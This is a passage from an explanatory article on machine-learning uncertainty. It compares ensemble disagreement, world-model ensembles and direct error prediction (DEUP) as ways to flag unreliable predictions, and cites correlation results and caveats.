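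With ten classes, their score ranked images almost exactly as mutual information did, with rank correlations of 0.96 or more. With 100 classes, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. A rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The score's main advantage is speed, since it needs only the mean and standard deviation of each label's probability. These correlations don't show whether either score identifies the images the model gets wrong.

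### How closely disagreement follows error

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the link between disagreement and error directly, in networks that first detect features, such as the colour of an animal's legs, and then choose a label from them. Disagreement about the label had a rank correlation of about −0.47 with being correct. Disagreement also helped to identify the features behind the problem. In one case, five networks put the probability of grey legs at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and fixing that feature at the ensemble's consensus removed a large share of the disagreement about the label.

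The link weakens with distance from the training data. Two studies tested ensembles of world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action.

| Prediction | Rank correlation between disagreement and error |
|---|---|
| Situations like those in training, in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) | 0.68 |
| Situations reached by random actions, in the same study | 0.03 |
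| One step ahead, in *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) | 0.56 |
| 11 to 15 steps ahead, in the same study | 0.20 |

Disagreement was useful for flagging bad predictions one step ahead, where it separated the worst quarter from the rest with a score of 0.80, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Further ahead, disagreement kept growing but became less and less useful for identifying which predictions were bad.

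*Nothing to Disagree About* also shows that a test can easily overstate how well disagreement predicts error. Both grow with the number of steps, so pooling all the steps produces a strong correlation between them. A score that only counts the steps correlates with error just as well. Researchers testing any score meant to flag doubtful predictions should therefore compare it with the simplest available substitute, as exchange-rate forecasters compare their models with a random walk.

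The result for random actions is more worrying, since people most need a warning in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found that combining disagreement with a measure of how close a situation is to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone. That measure doesn't depend on the networks' predictions, so it can flag a doubtful prediction even when the networks agree.

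### Predicting the error directly

An analyst with a record of errors can also train a model to predict them. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, propose this because the variance across an ensemble misses any error that all its members share. They define the uncertainty that matters as the excess risk, the expected loss of a prediction minus the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer from noise. For a numerical forecast $f(x)$ judged by squared error, that is

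$$\mathrm{ER}(x) = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{expected squared error}} - \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} = \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2 ,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the true mean and $\sigma^2(x)$ the noise variance. This is the squared error that the spread is supposed to estimate, and the definition doesn't assume that any model is true. The procedure has four steps:

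1. The analyst trains the main model, which may be a single network or an average.
2. The analyst runs it on held-out cases and records the loss on each.
3. A second model learns to predict the loss from the input.
4. For a new input, the analyst takes the predicted loss and subtracts an estimate of the noise, for instance from repeated measurements at the same input.

In the price example, a new tax pushed the price 50 above the averaged forecast while the spread stayed at 71. The second model can learn to predict the resulting squared errors of about 2,500 only if some of the held-out prices date from after the tax. Otherwise it will underestimate the error, just as the spread does. The weather forecasters' method fits its variance to recent errors, so it too can account for a change only after the change has affected those errors.

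Held-out cases are expensive when measurements are expensive, but an analyst who is choosing data gets them without extra measurements, because each new measurement is a held-out case for the model as it stood just before. However, the main model changes after every round, so an error recorded earlier may no longer apply. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model, which estimates the main model's error, extra inputs such as how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood and how much an ensemble disagrees there. The spread is then one input among several, and the second model learns from past errors how much error usually goes with it. When they removed these extra inputs, the estimates became unreliable.

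One of their illustrations uses a Gaussian process fitted to points in two ranges with a gap between them. In the gap, its standard deviation is far smaller than its distance from the true curve. After five more points are added, the standard deviation is close to zero everywhere, so a procedure that picks the next measurement by variance would not favor returning to the gap. The second model, which learns from the earlier errors in the gap, still marks it as doubtful.

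In a larger test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score ranked its losses on photographs of house numbers. To get errors on unfamiliar images without using any house numbers, they trained networks on some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the losses on the classes left out. Direct prediction gave a small but useful improvement over a deep ensemble. Its rank correlation with the loss was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the ensemble and 0.29 for dropout, which creates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. The deep ensemble did as well as direct prediction at telling house numbers apart from CIFAR-10 images.

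They also used direct prediction to search for the highest point of a function with ten inputs and many false peaks. A search guided by a Gaussian process's variance got stuck on false peaks, while the search guided by predicted error consistently reached the true one, though there were only three runs.

*Selective Prediction Intervals* provides more recent support for learning when to abstain. Its networks contain a gate, trained along with the predictions, that accepts or rejects each case. The gate was better than ensemble disagreement at withholding bad predictions on all 20 data sets.

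The second model, which learns from the first model's errors, can be wrong. Lahlou and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Viktor Bengs and co-authors, who found that models trained in a similar way gave poor uncertainty estimates. If the analyst has no estimate of the noise, the predicted loss mixes noise with ignorance. It is still a good score for deciding which predictions to withhold, but an analyst who uses it to choose new measurements may pick noisy inputs where more data won't help.

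The held-out errors must also come from conditions like those of the prediction. No shuttle flight before the Challenger accident took off below 53°F, so an error model trained on those flights would also have had to extrapolate to 31°F.
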